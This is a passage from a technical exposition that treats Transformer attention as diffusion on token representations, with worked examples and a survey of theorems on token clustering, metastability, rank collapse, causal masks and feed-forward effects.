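Attention with an identity value matrix is therefore an Euler step of graph diffusion with step size $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, followed by uniform growth. Since $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ is below 1, the smoothing step stays within the stability limit however large $\gamma$ is. Layer normalization removes the growth, but if a model normalizes only the inputs of its sub-layers, the growth remains in the running sum and only the vectors passed to the next sub-layer have standard size.

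Consider two tokens at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with all attention weights equal to ½ and $\gamma=1$. The average is $(0.5,0.5)$, so the tokens move to $(1.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1.5)$. The cosine of the angle between them, a standard measure of how similar two vectors are, rises from 0 to

$$\frac{1.5\times0.5+0.5\times1.5}{1.5^2+0.5^2}=\frac{1.5}{2.5}=0.6$$

A second identical layer raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.97.

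The distance between the two tokens is still $\sqrt2$ after the layer, though, because uniform attention adds the same vector to both. Attention also makes both tokens longer, so the distance falls to 0.89 once they are normalized to length 1. So in this example, attention and normalization together concentrate the tokens.

### Reversing the sign of the value matrix

With the value matrix $-I$ in place of $I$, the same algebra gives

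$$x-\gamma Ax=(1-\gamma)\,x-\gamma\,(A-I)\,x$$

The diffusion term now has a minus sign, which increases the differences between tokens. With $\gamma=0.5$, the two tokens move to $(0.75,-0.25)$ and $(-0.25,0.75)$, and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.6 as the angle between them widens from 90 to 127 degrees. With $\gamma=1$, they point in exactly opposite directions. Each token still gives the most weight to the tokens that score highest, but it moves away from them.

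For any value matrix $V$, since the weights sum to 1,

$$x_i+\gamma\sum_j\alpha_{ij}Vx_j=(I+\gamma V)\,x_i+\gamma V\sum_j\alpha_{ij}(x_j-x_i)$$

The first term involves only token $i$. Lu and colleagues would have to call this motion convection, even though it takes place inside the attention sub-layer. The second term contains all of the interaction, and $V$ determines its direction. $V$ multiplies a vector along one of its eigenvectors by a number, the eigenvalue. Tokens move toward the weighted average of the others along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and away from it along those with negative eigenvalues, so a single layer can smooth in some directions and sharpen in others. *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies* (2022) gives the same account of graph networks, with positive eigenvalues attracting neighbouring nodes and negative ones repelling them.

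Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed this effect over many layers in a simplified Transformer with residual connections and the same attention weights and matrices in every layer, but no feed-forward sub-layers or normalization. All tokens end up pointing in the same direction as depth grows if the product of the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it has only positive eigenvalues. This does not happen if the eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0.

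The lower limit is there because a negative sign reliably means repulsion only when the steps are small enough. Strong repulsion can overshoot. In the two-token example with $V=-I$ and $\gamma=3$, the tokens land at $(-0.5,-1.5)$ and $(-1.5,-0.5)$, and their cosine is 0.6 again because both have jumped past the origin.

The value matrix alone does not determine whether attention in a real model attracts or repels. When a model normalizes the input of each sub-layer, a learned scale $g$ multiplies the vectors before the query, key and value matrices do. If every entry of $g$ is negative, queries and keys both change sign, so their scores stay the same, but the values also change sign and attraction becomes repulsion. Dovonon and colleagues saw this reversal when they applied a single layer to an image 128 times.

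### A heat equation and its reverse

To ask whether tokens diffuse in the second sense, mathematicians replace the individual tokens with a density $\rho(x,t)$, which gives the share of tokens near each point of representation space. This is the mean-field limit, and it presupposes very many tokens. If a token at $x$ has velocity $v$, the density obeys the continuity equation

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\operatorname{div}(\rho v)=0$$

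The divergence, div, measures the net flow out of a small region. The equation means only that tokens move and none appear or vanish. In attention, $v$ depends on $\rho$, because each token's velocity depends on where the others are.

Textbooks often explain diffusion by the random jostling of molecules, and nothing in this equation is random. Diffusion does not need randomness, however. As *Quantitative Diffusive Limits for Singular Nonlocal Transport* (2026) explains, the heat equation $\partial\rho/\partial t=\Delta\rho$ is exactly the continuity equation with velocity

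$$v=-\nabla\log\rho$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives, and $\nabla\log\rho$ is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so it points in the direction in which the density rises most steeply. Particles that move in the opposite direction, at the speed the formula gives, spread as heat does. The formula fails for a finite set of particles because their density is a set of isolated spikes, which has no gradient. Numerical methods of this kind therefore first blur the particles into a smooth density.

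In *Sinkformers*, Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) derived the heat equation from a modified form of attention. Each row of the attention matrix holds the weights that one token gives to all the tokens, and softmax makes each row sum to 1. The columns, which hold the weights each token receives, need not sum to 1. A Sinkformer is a Transformer that uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to rescale the rows and columns in turn until they all sum to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic.

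An insulated rod conserves its total heat as its temperature evens out, but softmax attention can even out token values without conserving their sum, because the columns of its matrix need not sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and the rows of their attention matrix are $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. A smoothing step of size ½ changes the values to 0.5 and 7.5, so their sum falls from 10 to 8. Sinkhorn's algorithm makes the matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that its columns also sum to 1, by changing the rows to $(0.75,0.25)$ and $(0.25,0.75)$. The same step then gives 1.25 and 8.75, which still sum to 10. In three trained models, for images, translation and 3D shapes, Sander and colleagues found that most columns already summed to nearly 1.

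Their theorem concerns attention layers alone, with the same weights in every layer, and requires

$$Q^\top K=K^\top Q=-V$$

with $Q^\top K$ positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. They let the attention become more and more concentrated on the nearest tokens. In this limit each token attends almost entirely to itself, and a term proportional to $Vx$, which involves no other token, dominates its velocity. Sander and colleagues subtract that term, just as the algebra above separates uniform growth from smoothing. What remains converges to $-\nabla\log\rho$, and the density then follows the heat equation.

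For softmax attention, with scores based on the distance between queries and keys, they derive a different equation:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}(x)=\operatorname{div}\!\Big(Q^\top K^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla\rho}{\rho}\big(K^{-1}Qx\big)\,\rho(x)\Big)$$

It is nonlinear in $\rho$. It is also nonlocal, because the change at $x$ depends on the density at $K^{-1}Qx$, the point matched by the query of a token at $x$. That point may be far from $x$, whereas in ordinary diffusion the change at $x$ depends only on the density in its immediate neighborhood.

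Rigollet, by contrast, states that softmax attention with identity matrices tends formally to a reverse heat equation, $\partial\rho/\partial t=-\Delta\rho$, in which spread-out tokens gather into peaks. The difference here comes from the sign of $V$, not from the choice between softmax and doubly stochastic normalization. If $Q$ and $K$ are both the identity, the distant point $K^{-1}Qx$ is $x$ itself, and the softmax equation of Sander and colleagues also becomes the ordinary heat equation. Their condition then requires $V=-I$, while Rigollet uses $V=I$.

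One can see why the sign decides by looking at a single token. For unit vectors, $\langle x,y\rangle=1-\|x-y\|^2/2$. If the scores are $\beta\langle x,y\rangle$ with a large constant $\beta$, the attention weights form a narrow bell curve around $x$, and this curve supplies the blurring that diffusion needs. When there are more tokens on one side of $x$ than on the other, the weighted average lies on the crowded side. To leading order, and ignoring motion off the sphere,

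$$\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j-x_i\approx\frac1\beta\,\nabla\log\rho(x_i)$$

With $V=-I$, the token moves away from regions where tokens are dense, and the density follows the heat equation. Changing the sign to $V=I$ reverses the motion, and the density follows the reverse heat equation. The sign of $V$ has the same effect in the general formula for doubly stochastic attention in the appendix to Sander and colleagues' paper, where replacing $V=-Q^\top K$ with $V=Q^\top K$ turns $\Delta\rho$ into $-\Delta\rho$.

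*A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) derives both limits in one setting. It keeps the tokens on a sphere, as an idealized layer normalization does. When $V$ is $I$ or $-I$, the dominant term $Vx$ points straight out of or into the sphere, so normalization cancels it and it doesn't have to be subtracted by hand. In simulations with $V=-I$ and 50,000 tokens on a circle, the histogram of positions closely followed the solution of the heat equation. In simulations with attraction and 10,000 tokens on a sphere, clusters formed where the reverse heat equation predicted them.

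The reverse equation is much harder to handle. Under it, the variance of a bell curve on a line shrinks at a constant rate of 2, so a curve with variance 1 collapses to a point at time ½ and the solution ends there. Ripples in the density also grow, and halving their wavelength quadruples the growth rate. Bruno and colleagues therefore prove only that a smooth solution of the heat equation, forward or reverse, nearly satisfies the attention equation when $\beta$ is large, not that the tokens follow that solution. These limits all assume a huge number of tokens, sharply concentrated attention and the same special matrices in every layer, so none of them describes a particular trained model. The two-token example shows that the sign of $V$ affects the direction of motion even without these assumptions.

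A doubly stochastic matrix is also incompatible with the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight already fills the first column, and no later token can attend to it. The same argument applies to each token in turn, so every token attends only to itself. Sander and colleagues therefore left the part of their translation model that writes text unchanged. Elsewhere, Sinkformers did about as well as ordinary Transformers or slightly better. On 3D shapes, Sinkhorn's algorithm raised the best accuracy of one design from 87.8% to 89.1%, but a stronger design fell from 93.2% to 93.1%. The Sinkformer's median translation score was 34.73, compared with 34.68 for the ordinary Transformer. These experiments did not impose $V=-Q^\top K$, so the gains are evidence for the normalization but provide little evidence about diffusion.

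### Attraction and spreading in the same layer

A layer has several heads, and their value matrices can have different signs. Peletier and Shalova (2025), in *Nonlinear diffusion limit of non-local interactions on a sphere*, study a toy Transformer with two heads. One attracts tokens over long distances, and the other, with a negative weight and very concentrated attention, repels only close neighbours. They drop the softmax normalization. As the range of the repulsion shrinks to zero, the expected equation is

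$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\operatorname{div}\big(\rho\,\nabla(W*\rho)\big)+\tfrac12\,\Delta(\rho^2)$$

The first term on the right is the attraction, where $W*\rho$ adds up the influence of all the tokens on a point. The second term is diffusion in the second sense, and it makes tokens spread faster where they are crowded. Physicists use this kind of diffusion to model gas in porous rock.

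Peletier and Shalova suggest that when a language model predicts the next word, attraction could select one or a few meanings, say "couch" and "tree", while local repulsion keeps close synonyms such as "sofa" available. They do not test this interpretation on a trained model. Their theorem also does not yet cover the toy Transformer, because they have not verified that attention's exponential weights meet one of the theorem's conditions.

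*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) shows that when tokens on a sphere only repel each other ($V=-I$), an interaction energy falls over time, and that the uniform distribution has the lowest energy. Whether the tokens reach that distribution is an open question. For more general matrices, the lowest-energy arrangement need not be uniform, and *Equilibrium measures for anisotropic exponential interaction energies with applications to transformers* (2026) notes that it depends heavily on the matrix's eigenvalues. Results are stronger for tokens that attract each other, and include theorems that they eventually form a single cluster.

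### Convection, advection or reaction

The physical name for the feed-forward sub-layer also depends on the sense chosen. If tokens are particles, the sub-layer gives each one a velocity that depends only on the particle's position and the layer. Putting such a velocity into the continuity equation gives what Sander and colleagues call an advection equation, which supports Lu and colleagues' use of "convection".

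If tokens are fixed places, a feed-forward layer changes the features at each place separately, as a chemical reaction does, whereas advection would carry them from one place to another. *A Unified Geometric Field Theory Framework for Transformers* (2025) accordingly describes a Transformer layer as a step of reaction–diffusion. *Feature Transportation Improves Graph Neural Networks* (2023) builds a graph network with separate terms for advection, diffusion and reaction, and its reaction term is a small feed-forward network applied to each node. *Supercharging Graph Transformers with Advective Diffusion* (2023) uses "advection" for messages that pass between neighbouring nodes, which Lu and colleagues would count as diffusion.

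| Part of the layer | Tokens as fixed places | Tokens as moving particles |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Quantity at a place | Position of a particle |
| Attention, value matrix $I$ | Diffusion (smoothing) | Attraction, reverse diffusion |
| Attention, value matrix $-I$ | Sharpening | Repulsion, diffusion |
| Feed-forward sub-layer | Reaction | Advection, or convection |

Lu and colleagues' terms thus combine the two columns. "Convection" fits the feed-forward layer only if tokens are particles, but attention between particles is diffusion in the physicist's sense only when the interaction is repulsive.

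Even for particles, "convection" suggests more than the mathematics contains. In a stream, all the dye is carried by one body of water with its own mass and momentum. Tokens have no such medium, but they share a function, so two tokens with the same vector at the same layer receive the same push from the feed-forward sub-layer, whatever text they belong to. The next layer has different weights and may push them in an unrelated direction. Water is also nearly incompressible, so a current can bend and stretch a patch of dye but cannot squeeze it into a much smaller volume. A feed-forward layer, by contrast, can compress a whole region of representation space almost to a point.

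## What is proved about tokens under repeated attention

Attention with an identity value matrix turns tokens toward one another, so a deep stack of such layers might make them all alike. Mathematicians have proved that it does, in a model that leaves out much of a Transformer. The model keeps $n$ tokens on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, which stands in for layer normalization. It has one attention head with $Q=K=V=I$ in every layer, no feed-forward sub-layers and no causal mask. Depth becomes a continuous time $t$, and token $i$ has the velocity

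$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j\right),\qquad Z_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}$$

where $P_xy=y-\langle x,y\rangle x$ removes the part of $y$ that points out of the sphere. The constant $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how selective attention is. At $\beta=0$ a token gives equal weight to all tokens, and at large $\beta$ it gives nearly all its weight to itself and its closest neighbours. If tokens have length $\sqrt d$ and serve as their own queries and keys, the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ leaves $\beta=\sqrt d$, or about 23 for vectors of 512 numbers. Trained query and key matrices can make attention far more or less selective than that.

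### All tokens end at one point

For any $\beta\ge0$ and any $d\ge3$, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single cluster, meaning that the distance between any two tokens goes to zero. A randomly drawn arrangement has zero probability of being an exception. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved this for attention in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, building on earlier work about synchronization on spheres, which generalizes a model of coupled oscillators that Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975. With $d=2$ and $\beta=0$, the attention equation is exactly Kuramoto's. The proof for $d\ge3$ doesn't work on the circle ($d=2$), but Rigollet reports that a 2025 paper proved that case.

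The argument rests on an energy that depends on how close the tokens are to one another:

$$E=\frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i Z_i\left\|\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right\|^2\ge0$$

The energy is highest when all tokens coincide, and it rises for as long as any token moves. A theorem by Stanisław Łojasiewicz on smooth functions of this type implies that every path converges to an arrangement at rest. There are many such arrangements. Two tokens at opposite poles, for example, stay in place because they pull on each other straight through the sphere, but if one tilts slightly, they swing together. Every arrangement at rest except the single cluster has an escape direction like this. The starting points that lead to these other arrangements form a set of zero volume, so the tokens gather into a single cluster from almost every starting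 point.

This gives the limit but not the speed of convergence. If all tokens start in the same open hemisphere, their distances to the final point shrink exponentially. Random tokens always meet this condition when $n\le d$, because they are linearly independent. Some vector $w$ therefore satisfies $\langle x_i,w\rangle=1$ for every $i$, which places all the tokens in the open hemisphere centered on the direction of $w$. For random vectors of the dimension that Llama 3 70B uses, this would cover prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. However, the exponential rate depends on $\beta$, $n$ and the tokens' starting positions, and it can be extremely small.

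The result can fail with infinitely many tokens (the mean-field limit). For small $\beta$, Rigollet cites exponential convergence to one point, provided the tokens' initial average is not zero. For large $\beta$, there is a counterexample on the circle in which the density may settle into several clusters and stay there.

### Groups that last exponentially long

Several clusters can persist for a long time even when the number of tokens is finite. Take two tight groups of equal size whose directions differ by an angle $\varphi$. A token gives the other group the weight $1/(1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)})$, and the angle closes at the rate

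$$-\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\frac{2\sin\varphi}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)}}$$

At a right angle, the gap closes at 31 degrees per unit of time when $\beta=1$ and at 0.005 degrees per unit of time when $\beta=10$. If each layer covers one unit of time, as a full residual step with $V=I$ does, eighty layers at $\beta=10$ would narrow the gap by less than half a degree.

Geshkovski, Koubbi, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved the general statement in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024). Tokens that start in well-separated sets first collapse within each set, in a time proportional to $\beta$. The resulting groups then last for a time exponential in $\beta$. During this metastable state the energy is almost flat, with a slope of order $e^{-c\beta}$ for some constant $c$, so the groups barely move. Over the whole run the energy rises in steps, staying nearly level for a long time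 in each arrangement and jumping whenever two groups merge.

Bruno and colleagues put these stages on one time scale for large $\beta$ and very many tokens, and found an earlier one. They allow any invertible $Q$, $K$ and $V$, as long as every layer shares them. In the limit, a token at $x$ attends to a single point on the sphere, in the direction $K^\top Qx$, and its velocity becomes

$$P_x\,\frac{VK^\top Qx}{\|K^\top Qx\|}$$

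No other token appears in this formula, so this motion is also convection in Lu and colleagues' sense. Within a time that does not grow with $\beta$, the tokens flatten onto the subspace that belongs to the eigenvalue of $VK^\top Q$ with the largest real part. With identity matrices, the velocity above is zero, so this phase does not occur. Then, over times of order $\beta$ and under stricter conditions on the matrices, the tokens follow the forward or reverse heat equation, and the reverse equation gathers them into groups. The groups merge over times exponential in $\beta$, starting with the closest pair while the others stay in place. The proof of the alignment phase requires a starting density that is positive everywhere on the sphere, but a few thousand tokens in a space of thousands of dimensions leave most of the sphere empty.

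Rigollet also connects the number of groups to mean-shift, an old clustering method. Mean-shift blurs the data into a smooth density and moves each point uphill toward the nearest peak. On the sphere, attention with identity matrices is the version of mean-shift that recomputes the density after every step, so the first groups should form at the peaks. For points from a bell curve on a line, the expected number of peaks grows as $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$. A separate calculation that starts from evenly spread tokens gives a number proportional to $\sqrt\beta$.

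In Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, the number of dimensions grows along with the number of tokens $N$. The tokens have length $\sqrt d$ and attend to all tokens but themselves. A token's cosine with its own group exceeds its cosine with any other group by at least some gap $\Delta$, so its own group has a score advantage of at least $\beta\sqrt N\,\Delta$, which outweighs the growing number of competitors. The groups survive for a time of order

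$$\frac{1}{\gamma N}\,e^{\beta\sqrt N\,\Delta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. For $N=1{,}024$, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.3$ and groups at right angles, this comes to some 260 billion layers. With a fixed number of tokens and unlimited depth, one cluster wins. If the number of tokens goes to infinity first, the groups are permanent. Gao and colleagues also asked whether random tokens would form such groups in the first place. In their simulations, the tokens drew together into nearly one direction when $\beta$ was small, and many small groups appeared only above a threshold.

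### Tokens at equal angles

One special case has an equation short enough to solve by hand. Suppose that every pair of tokens has the same cosine $\rho$. By symmetry this remains true, and a single number describes the whole system. A token's own weight is proportional to $e^\beta$ and that of each other token to $e^{\beta\rho}$. Projecting the attention output and taking its product with another token gives

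$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^\beta+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so $\rho=0$ is a natural starting value. For four tokens and $\beta=1$, the initial rate is $2/(e+3)\approx0.35$. The rate rises to about 0.55 near $\rho=0.4$ and then falls. In a numerical integration of the equation, the cosine reaches 0.9 after about 2.1 units of time and 0.99 after 3.3. With $\beta=10$, the initial rate is only 0.00009.

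More tokens delay the collapse only a little. At fixed $\beta$ and large $n$, the cosine first grows roughly as $(e^{2t}-1)/n$, so it becomes sizeable after about $\tfrac12\log n$ units of time, or 3.5 for a thousand tokens. Gao and colleagues found that this time also grew logarithmically with $n$ in their simulations at small $\beta$.

Close to the cluster, the gap $\varepsilon=1-\rho$ obeys $d\varepsilon/dt\approx-2\varepsilon$ and so decays as $e^{-2t}$ for every $\beta$. Many proofs replace the softmax denominator $Z_i$ with $n$ to simplify the analysis. This changes the final decay rate from 2 to $2e^\beta$, which is about 44,000 at $\beta=10$. Results for the simplified version can therefore be a good guide to where tokens go, but not to how fast.

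### Normalization before or after attention

The decay as $e^{-2t}$ applies to models that normalize after each addition. In models that normalize the input of each sub-layer instead, the running sum grows. Write a token as a length $r$ times a direction. Attention pushes the direction as before, but the same push turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, so the speed of turning is divided by $r$. Once the tokens nearly agree, each one receives an average that points along itself, and $r$ grows by about one per unit of time. The gap then obeys

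$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\approx-\frac{2\varepsilon}{t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\varepsilon\sim\frac{1}{t^2}$$

After ten units of time, $e^{-2t}$ is two billionths, while $1/t^2$ is one hundredth. The tokens still end in one cluster under both arrangements. Rigollet takes the difference as support for the practical view that normalizing first makes better use of depth. A simulation with random weights and vectors of 512 numbers showed the same ordering.

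Long inputs cause a separate problem when $\beta$ is fixed, because the combined weight of the other tokens grows with $n$ until each token receives nearly the plain average of all. Some long-context models, including Qwen, therefore let $\beta$ grow as $\gamma\log n$, where $\gamma$ is now a constant and not a step size. In the equal-angle model, a token's weight on itself is then proportional to $n^\gamma$, and its total weight on the others to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two weights are equal when $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$. As $n\to\infty$, the outputs of a single attention layer all point the same way if $\gamma$ is below this value, and their cosine stays at $\rho$ if it is above. At this value, each output is half the token itself and half the average of the others, and the cosine between outputs is $4\rho/(1+3\rho)$. For example, $\rho=0.5$ gives a critical $\gamma$ of 2 and an output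 cosine of 0.8. These figures describe attention's output before the residual connection adds it to the token.

### Rank collapse without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had already proved a collapse for discrete layers in *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021). In a stack of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward sub-layers, the matrix whose rows are the tokens approaches a rank-one matrix with all rows equal. The convergence is doubly exponential in depth, so the number of digits to which the rows agree grows exponentially.

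A rough calculation explains the speed. If the tokens differ from one another by about $\varepsilon$, the attention weights of two tokens differ only by about $\varepsilon^2$, because adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its softmax weights. These weights multiply vectors that differ by about $\varepsilon$, so the outputs differ by about $\varepsilon^3$. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 after one layer and to $10^{-9}$ after the next.

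A residual connection changes this because it carries the old differences forward. With $V=I$ and nearly equal tokens, a layer preserves the differences and doubles the part that the tokens share, so the relative difference halves with each layer, which is ordinary exponential decay. If the value matrix is zero, the tokens don't move. Dong et al. accordingly found that a network with residual connections need not collapse. In their analysis, feed-forward sub-layers slow the collapse because they can stretch the differences between tokens. They can't undo a finished collapse, because they give identical inputs the same output.

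Residual connections do not guarantee that tokens stay distinct either. A common remedy is to multiply the attention output by $1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ layers. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which this scaling weakened the collapse but tokens still partly clustered.

### Other weights and positional encoding

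*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) drops normalization and allows more general matrices. The outcome depends on $W$, which defines the score $x_i^\top Wx_j$ between two tokens, and on $A=W(V^\top)^{-1}$. When $W$ is positive definite and $A$ is negative definite, every token converges to the origin. The simplest case is $W=I$ and $V=-I$. When $A$ is symmetric and positive definite, distances between tokens never shrink when measured in a norm defined by $A$.

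That last result is compatible with clustering, because the distances between tokens can grow while the angles between them shrink. In a simulation with $V=2I$, the tokens moved toward infinity in a few groups, and each group shared a direction.

Pham and colleagues find that absolute positional encoding, which changes a token's starting vector, has little effect on these dynamics. Rotary encoding, which most recent language models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, so it alters the attention scores in every layer. They find that it promotes divergence to infinity. In their experiments, models with weights that drive tokens to the origin performed worse.

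### Causal masks can hold tokens apart

With a causal mask, $V$ alone determines the path of the first token. If $V=I$, this token never moves, and Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved in 2024 that all later tokens join it for any $Q$ and $K$. If $V$ has distinct positive eigenvalues, the first token turns toward the eigenvector $\xi$ with the largest eigenvalue, or toward $-\xi$. They conjectured that every other token also turns toward $\xi$ or $-\xi$, leaving at most two opposite clusters.

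Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved part of this in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. Once the earlier tokens have settled at $\pm\xi$, the next one returns arbitrarily close to $\pm\xi$ again and again, except along one path. Their abstract gives the condition as a positive largest eigenvalue, but the theorem also requires a symmetric $V$ and a particular block structure in $Q^\top K$.

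Without that structure the conjecture is false, as Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, shows with two tokens in a plane. Let $V$ multiply the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token sits at $(1,0)$. The second is at $(-0.8,0.6)$, and the score matrix makes it give weight ⅓ to the first token and ⅔ to itself. Attention's output for the second token is then

$$\tfrac13(8,0)+\tfrac23(-6.4,\,1.8)=(-1.6,\,1.2)=2\,(-0.8,\,0.6)$$

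This points along the token itself, so the token stays where it is. If it drifts toward $(-1,0)$, its attention weight on itself falls and the first token pulls it back. If it drifts the other way, its weight on itself rises and $V$ pushes it back toward the pole. Of 20,000 simulated random starts, 38% ended in such a position, away from both poles. The same arrangement attracts tokens when the layers are discrete, for every step size.

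Yi also constructs a stable arrangement of three tokens, each at least 90 degrees from the others. But if the largest eigenvalue occurs more than once, a trapped token can escape sideways within that eigenvalue's eigenspace, and every arrangement except the single cluster is unstable. So when attention is causal, the value matrix alone does not determine where tokens gather, because queries and keys can also create meeting points.

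### Random value matrices

Before training, a Transformer's value matrices are random and differ from layer to layer. Fedorov and colleagues study this case with fixed $Q$ and $K$, normalization onto the sphere, and attention outputs scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. As $L\to\infty$, the tokens follow a random motion in which the same noise matrix acts on all of them. Two tokens with $Q^\top K=I$ have only two possible fates. They merge, or they end up at opposite points of the sphere. The second outcome has positive probability exactly when

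$$d-2<\cosh(2\beta)$$

In four dimensions this requires $\beta$ above 0.66, and in 512 dimensions above about 3.5, well below the 23 that unit queries and keys would give. If each token attends almost entirely to itself, every layer applies nearly the same linear map to both tokens. Repeated random linear maps bring different vectors onto a common line, but a linear map treats $x$ and $-x$ alike, so the two tokens may end up at opposite points on that line. More attention to the other token breaks this symmetry and favours merging.

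The proof covers two tokens. In simulations with more tokens, opposite pairs also appeared and persisted. Fedorov and colleagues saw no metastable state for the values they tried, so the exponentially long-lived groups may depend on having the same weights in every layer.

Noise that acts on each token independently instead adds ordinary diffusion to the density. At $\beta=0$, the uniform distribution on the circle is the only stationary state once this noise is strong enough relative to the attraction. Rigollet says a quantitative account for $\beta>0$ is largely open.

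### What the feed-forward layer adds

Almost all of these proofs leave out the feed-forward layers, which Lu and colleagues treat as convection. Bruno and colleagues remark that a feed-forward network would act as a drift whose effect depends on its strength relative to attention. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus, 2026) quantifies that strength. Attention's output is a weighted average of vectors $Vx_j$, so its length never exceeds $\|V\|$, the largest factor by which $V$ stretches a vector. If a feed-forward layer pushes tokens toward a chosen point with a strength greater than $\|V\|$ everywhere except near that point and its opposite pole, it brings almost every arrangement of tokens into a small neighbourhood of the chosen point, for any $Q$, $K$ and $V$.

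A weaker push can fail, for example when $V$ turns every vector by a right angle. Attention then moves tokens gathered at one point sideways at speed 1, and a feed-forward layer with a speed below 1 cannot hold them there. In simulations with 100 tokens in ten dimensions, the outcome changed sharply from failure to success when the feed-forward speed reached $\|V\|$.

The theorem proves that a suitable feed-forward layer exists, but nothing implies that training would find it. The layer has a single hidden neuron, whose activation function is designed for the purpose and unlike any in ordinary use. The construction also extends to several target points, so the layer can sort tokens into chosen groups. In deployed models, Maranzatto and colleagues found feed-forward layers that exceed the threshold in parts of the space and later ones that stay below it, so neither attention nor feed-forward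 dominates throughout.

Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, show that convection from a feed-forward layer can create clusters even when attention pushes tokens apart. When $V=-I$, the uniform distribution minimizes the energy of attention alone. Adding a feed-forward layer changes that energy, and for generic weights the stationary distributions consist of isolated points. Repulsion still limits the clustering. On the circle, for large $\beta$ and a stable stationary state, a cluster of several points no wider than $1/(2\sqrt\beta)$ holds at most about 57% of the tokens, so they cannot all gather in one place. These results require feed-forward weights with a special symmetry, which makes the layer's push on the tokens the gradient of some function, and the main results omit the softmax denominator.

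All the weights so far are chosen by mathematicians or drawn at random. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, train the feed-forward part. Attention stays fixed and attractive, each token receives a little independent noise, and training minimizes a loss at the final layer plus a penalty on large weights. Let $\Delta(t)$ now denote how far the energy is from its value in the clustered state, and $T$ the total depth. For the best possible weights,

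$$\Delta(t)\le C\left(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\right)$$

with constants $C$ and $a$ that do not depend on $T$. The first term allows the tokens to start outside a cluster, and the second allows them to leave it again near the end. In a deep network both terms are tiny in between, so the tokens stay clustered through most of the layers.

The penalty on large weights explains this shape. Attention would undo an early push away from the cluster, so large weights in the early or middle layers would add a lot to the penalty and barely affect the loss. A push in the last few layers still shows in the output. Isobe and colleagues prove that even a single step of gradient descent from zero weights can start such an escape, unless the clustered state already suits the loss. They simulated 64 particles in a plane, and in their reference setting all 20 runs clustered, stayed together and then spread.

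The model has no causal mask, and its loss depends on the distribution of all final tokens, whereas a language model predicts a particular next token at each position. The theorem also requires that the tokens start somewhat biased toward a cluster and that the loss vary little compared with the penalty. Still, the theorem shows that attention can cluster tokens in a trained network whose final tokens are spread out.

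### The assumptions next to a real Transformer

The table compares the theorems with a model that generates text. "Sphere" means that the tokens keep length 1.

| Result | Attention weights | Feed-forward layer and mask | Normalization | What the tokens do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text-generating Transformer | Learned, different in every layer and head | Both present | Usually before each sub-layer | |
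| Single-cluster theorem | $Q=K=V=I$ in every layer | Neither | Sphere | Reach one point at infinite depth |
| Metastable groups | The same, large $\beta$ | Neither | Sphere | Stay in groups for a time exponential in $\beta$ |
| Rank collapse (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas) | Bounded | Neither, and no residual connection | None | Become equal doubly exponentially |
| Bruno and colleagues, alignment phase | Any invertible matrices, shared by all layers, $\beta\to\infty$ | Neither | Sphere | Flatten onto a subspace |
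| Gao and colleagues | Identity, no attention to self, $d$ grows with $n$ | Neither | Sphere | Stay in many groups |
| Pham and colleagues | Shared, with conditions on signs | Neither | None | Shrink to zero or diverge |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Symmetric $V$, block structure in $Q^\top K$ | Mask only | Sphere | Return to $\pm\xi$ |
| Yi | Fixed, chosen as counterexamples | Mask only | Sphere | Can stay apart |
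| Fedorov and colleagues | Random $V$ in each layer, $Q^\top K=I$, two tokens | Neither | Sphere | Merge or end up opposite |
| Maranzatto and colleagues | Any | Designed feed-forward layer | Sphere | Go to a chosen point |
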